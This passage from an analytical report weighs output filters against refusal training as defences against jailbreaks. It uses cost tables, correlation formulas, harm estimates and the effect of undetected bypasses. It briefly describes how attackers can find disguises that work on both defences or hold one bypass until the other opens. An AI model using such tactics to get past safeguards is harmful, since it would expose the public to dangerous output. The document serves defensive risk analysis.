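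The cost of a training revision is harder to estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of research and development computing in one week of that month. If research and development took just over half of the bill that Downing reports, safety work would have cost about $10 million a week. That figure covers all safety work and combines data from different periods, so it gives only a sense of scale for the assumed $10 million per revision.

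| Yearly cost of running the language model | Filter using 1% | Filter using 23.7% | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36.5 million (10 million exchanges a day) | $3 million | $11 million | $24 million |
| $500 million | $7 million | $121 million | $24 million |
| $2.2 billion | $24 million | $524 million | $24 million |
| $2.7 billion (Anthropic in 2025) | $29 million | $642 million | $24 million |
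| $10 billion | $102 million | $2.4 billion | $24 million |

The newer filter is cheaper than training until the language model costs $2.2 billion a year to run, or about 600 million exchanges a day at a cent each. The older filter is cheaper than training only until the model costs $93 million a year, or about 25 million exchanges a day. Anthropic's improvements to its filter therefore raised that threshold about 24-fold.

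The crossover also depends heavily on the price of a training revision. At $50 million per revision, the crossover would rise to about $12 billion a year for the newer filter. At $1 million, training would be cheaper for almost any large service. Training costs may rise as a company grows, because companies with more traffic often train larger models.

When the two defences cost the same, the filter is open to attack 23% of the time and training 60%. If training withstood attack for 300 days instead of 60, it would also be open 23% of the time. It would then need less than one revision a year, and the crossover would fall to about $700 million.

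Mistaken blocks may also cost more than the computing needed to run a filter. The newer filter uses 0.01 cents of computing per exchange and wrongly blocks one exchange in 2,000, so computing costs 20 cents per mistaken block. Mistaken blocks cost more than computing if each one costs the user more than 20 cents in lost time or a worse answer. At the assumed $5 each and 10 million exchanges a day, they cost $9.1 million a year, while computing costs less than $400,000.

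### Using both defences

The usual calculation for layered defences, as in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), multiplies their chances of failure. If the filter and the training fail independently, both are open to attack about 14% of the time (0.23 × 0.60).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for defences that do not fail independently. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each fails and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then:

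chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

They apply it to two defences checking the same request, but it works equally well for shares of time.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both defences open | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 51 |
| 0.2 | 18% | 66 |
| 0.45 | 23% | 84 |

A correlation of 0.45 is the highest possible with these numbers. At that correlation, the filter is open only when the training is open too, so the training adds no protection.

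Correlation matters more when each defence is strong. With a correlation of 0.3, two defences that are each open 10% of the time are both open 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. If each is open 1% of the time, the same correlation raises the time both are open from 0.01% to 0.31%, about 30 times as much.

Attackers can create such correlation by looking for disguises that work on both defences. They can also save a way past the model's refusals until someone finds a way past the filter. But when an output filter blocks a harmful answer, it also reveals that the refusal training failed, which could help the developer fix it sooner.

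Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. The strongest was a classifier that cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, though a second attack still succeeded 19% of the time. Together, the other six let through 57% of attacks, which was more than the 47% predicted from separate tests but less than the 65% that the best of the six let through alone. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested did better than the stronger safeguard in the pair.

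Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered with any of the safeguards. Four of the seven safeguards also left the model's answer unchanged for nearly every attack. Adding layers increased false positives. The combined system refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%, although these prompts were harder to judge than everyday requests. None of the seven safeguards was refusal training, so the experiment provides no correlation for the table above.

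### How much harm one failure does

Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk of misuse much as Amer and colleagues did, by multiplying the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage. This calculation gives very different results for spam and for dangerous requests.

Suppose 8 million of 10 million daily emails are spam, and each one that reaches an inbox wastes one second of a reader's time, worth one cent. Without a filter, spam costs readers $80,000 a day. Nobody would be happy with a filter that let everything through 23% of the time, but it would still save readers more than $61,000 a day.

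For the language model, suppose attackers make ten harmful requests a day and get answers to all of them whenever the defences are open. Training alone would let through 2,190 harmful answers a year. Adding the newer filter would reduce this to 505 if the two failed independently. The filter would cost about $11.8 million a year, mostly in false positives. That is about $7,000 for each harmful answer prevented, so the filter would be worthwhile only if the average harmful answer caused more damage than that. If the two defences' failures were as correlated as possible, this threshold would rise to about $8,800, so for ordinary misuse the average damage matters much more than the correlation.

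Suppose one harmful answer in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. With 505 harmful answers a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. A correlation of 0.2 would raise it to 48%. Repairing the filter in two days and the training in ten would cut harmful answers to 17 a year and the yearly chance of catastrophe to 1.7%. But with those repair times, a correlation of 0.2 would more than triple the chance, to 6%. A developer trying to prevent catastrophes therefore needs both fast repairs and defences that fail in different ways.

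The time an attacker needs to cause harm matters too. Clymer and colleagues simulated novices working for weeks or months on a dangerous project. The risk passed the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that responded within a month would have acted in time. They chose the simulation's settings, including the one-month response, for illustration. They warn that a month would be too slow if someone could cause large-scale harm within days, and they do not solve that problem.

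The length of each opening affects the break-even rule. A filter with B = 60 and T = 18 opens about five times a year for 18 days, while training with B = 300 and T = 90 opens about once a year for 90 days. Both are open 23% of the time, but a project that needs 30 days of uninterrupted help can finish only during the 90-day opening. An attacker who can save partial results has less need of uninterrupted help, and one who needs only a single day can use any opening.

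### Bypasses that nobody detects

The calculation assumes that the developer eventually finds and fixes every bypass. The 18 days for Fable 5 do not include any time before Amazon reported the problem.

Suppose the developer repairs nine bypasses in ten on schedule but takes a year to close the tenth because nobody notices it. The filter's average response time rises from 18 days to about 53, and the share of time it is open rises from 23% to 47%. For training, the share rises from 60% to 66%, so the gap between the two defences shrinks from 37 percentage points to 19. If nobody ever detects a bypass, the defence stays open until an unrelated update closes it.

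The calculation also treats each defence as either fully open or fully closed. Clymer and colleagues instead measure how much time safeguards add to an attacker's project. Suppose a novice with an unguarded model would need 40 days for a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the same chance requires 60 days of work, and anyone willing to spend only 50 gives up before reaching it. Safeguards can therefore prevent some harm even when a persistent attacker can get past them. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

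The time to bypass is unlikely to stay at 60 days either. It could lengthen as the developer fixes the easiest weaknesses, or shorten as more people search for them. If the developer publishes the weights, the time to respond is infinite for any copy an attacker has already downloaded.
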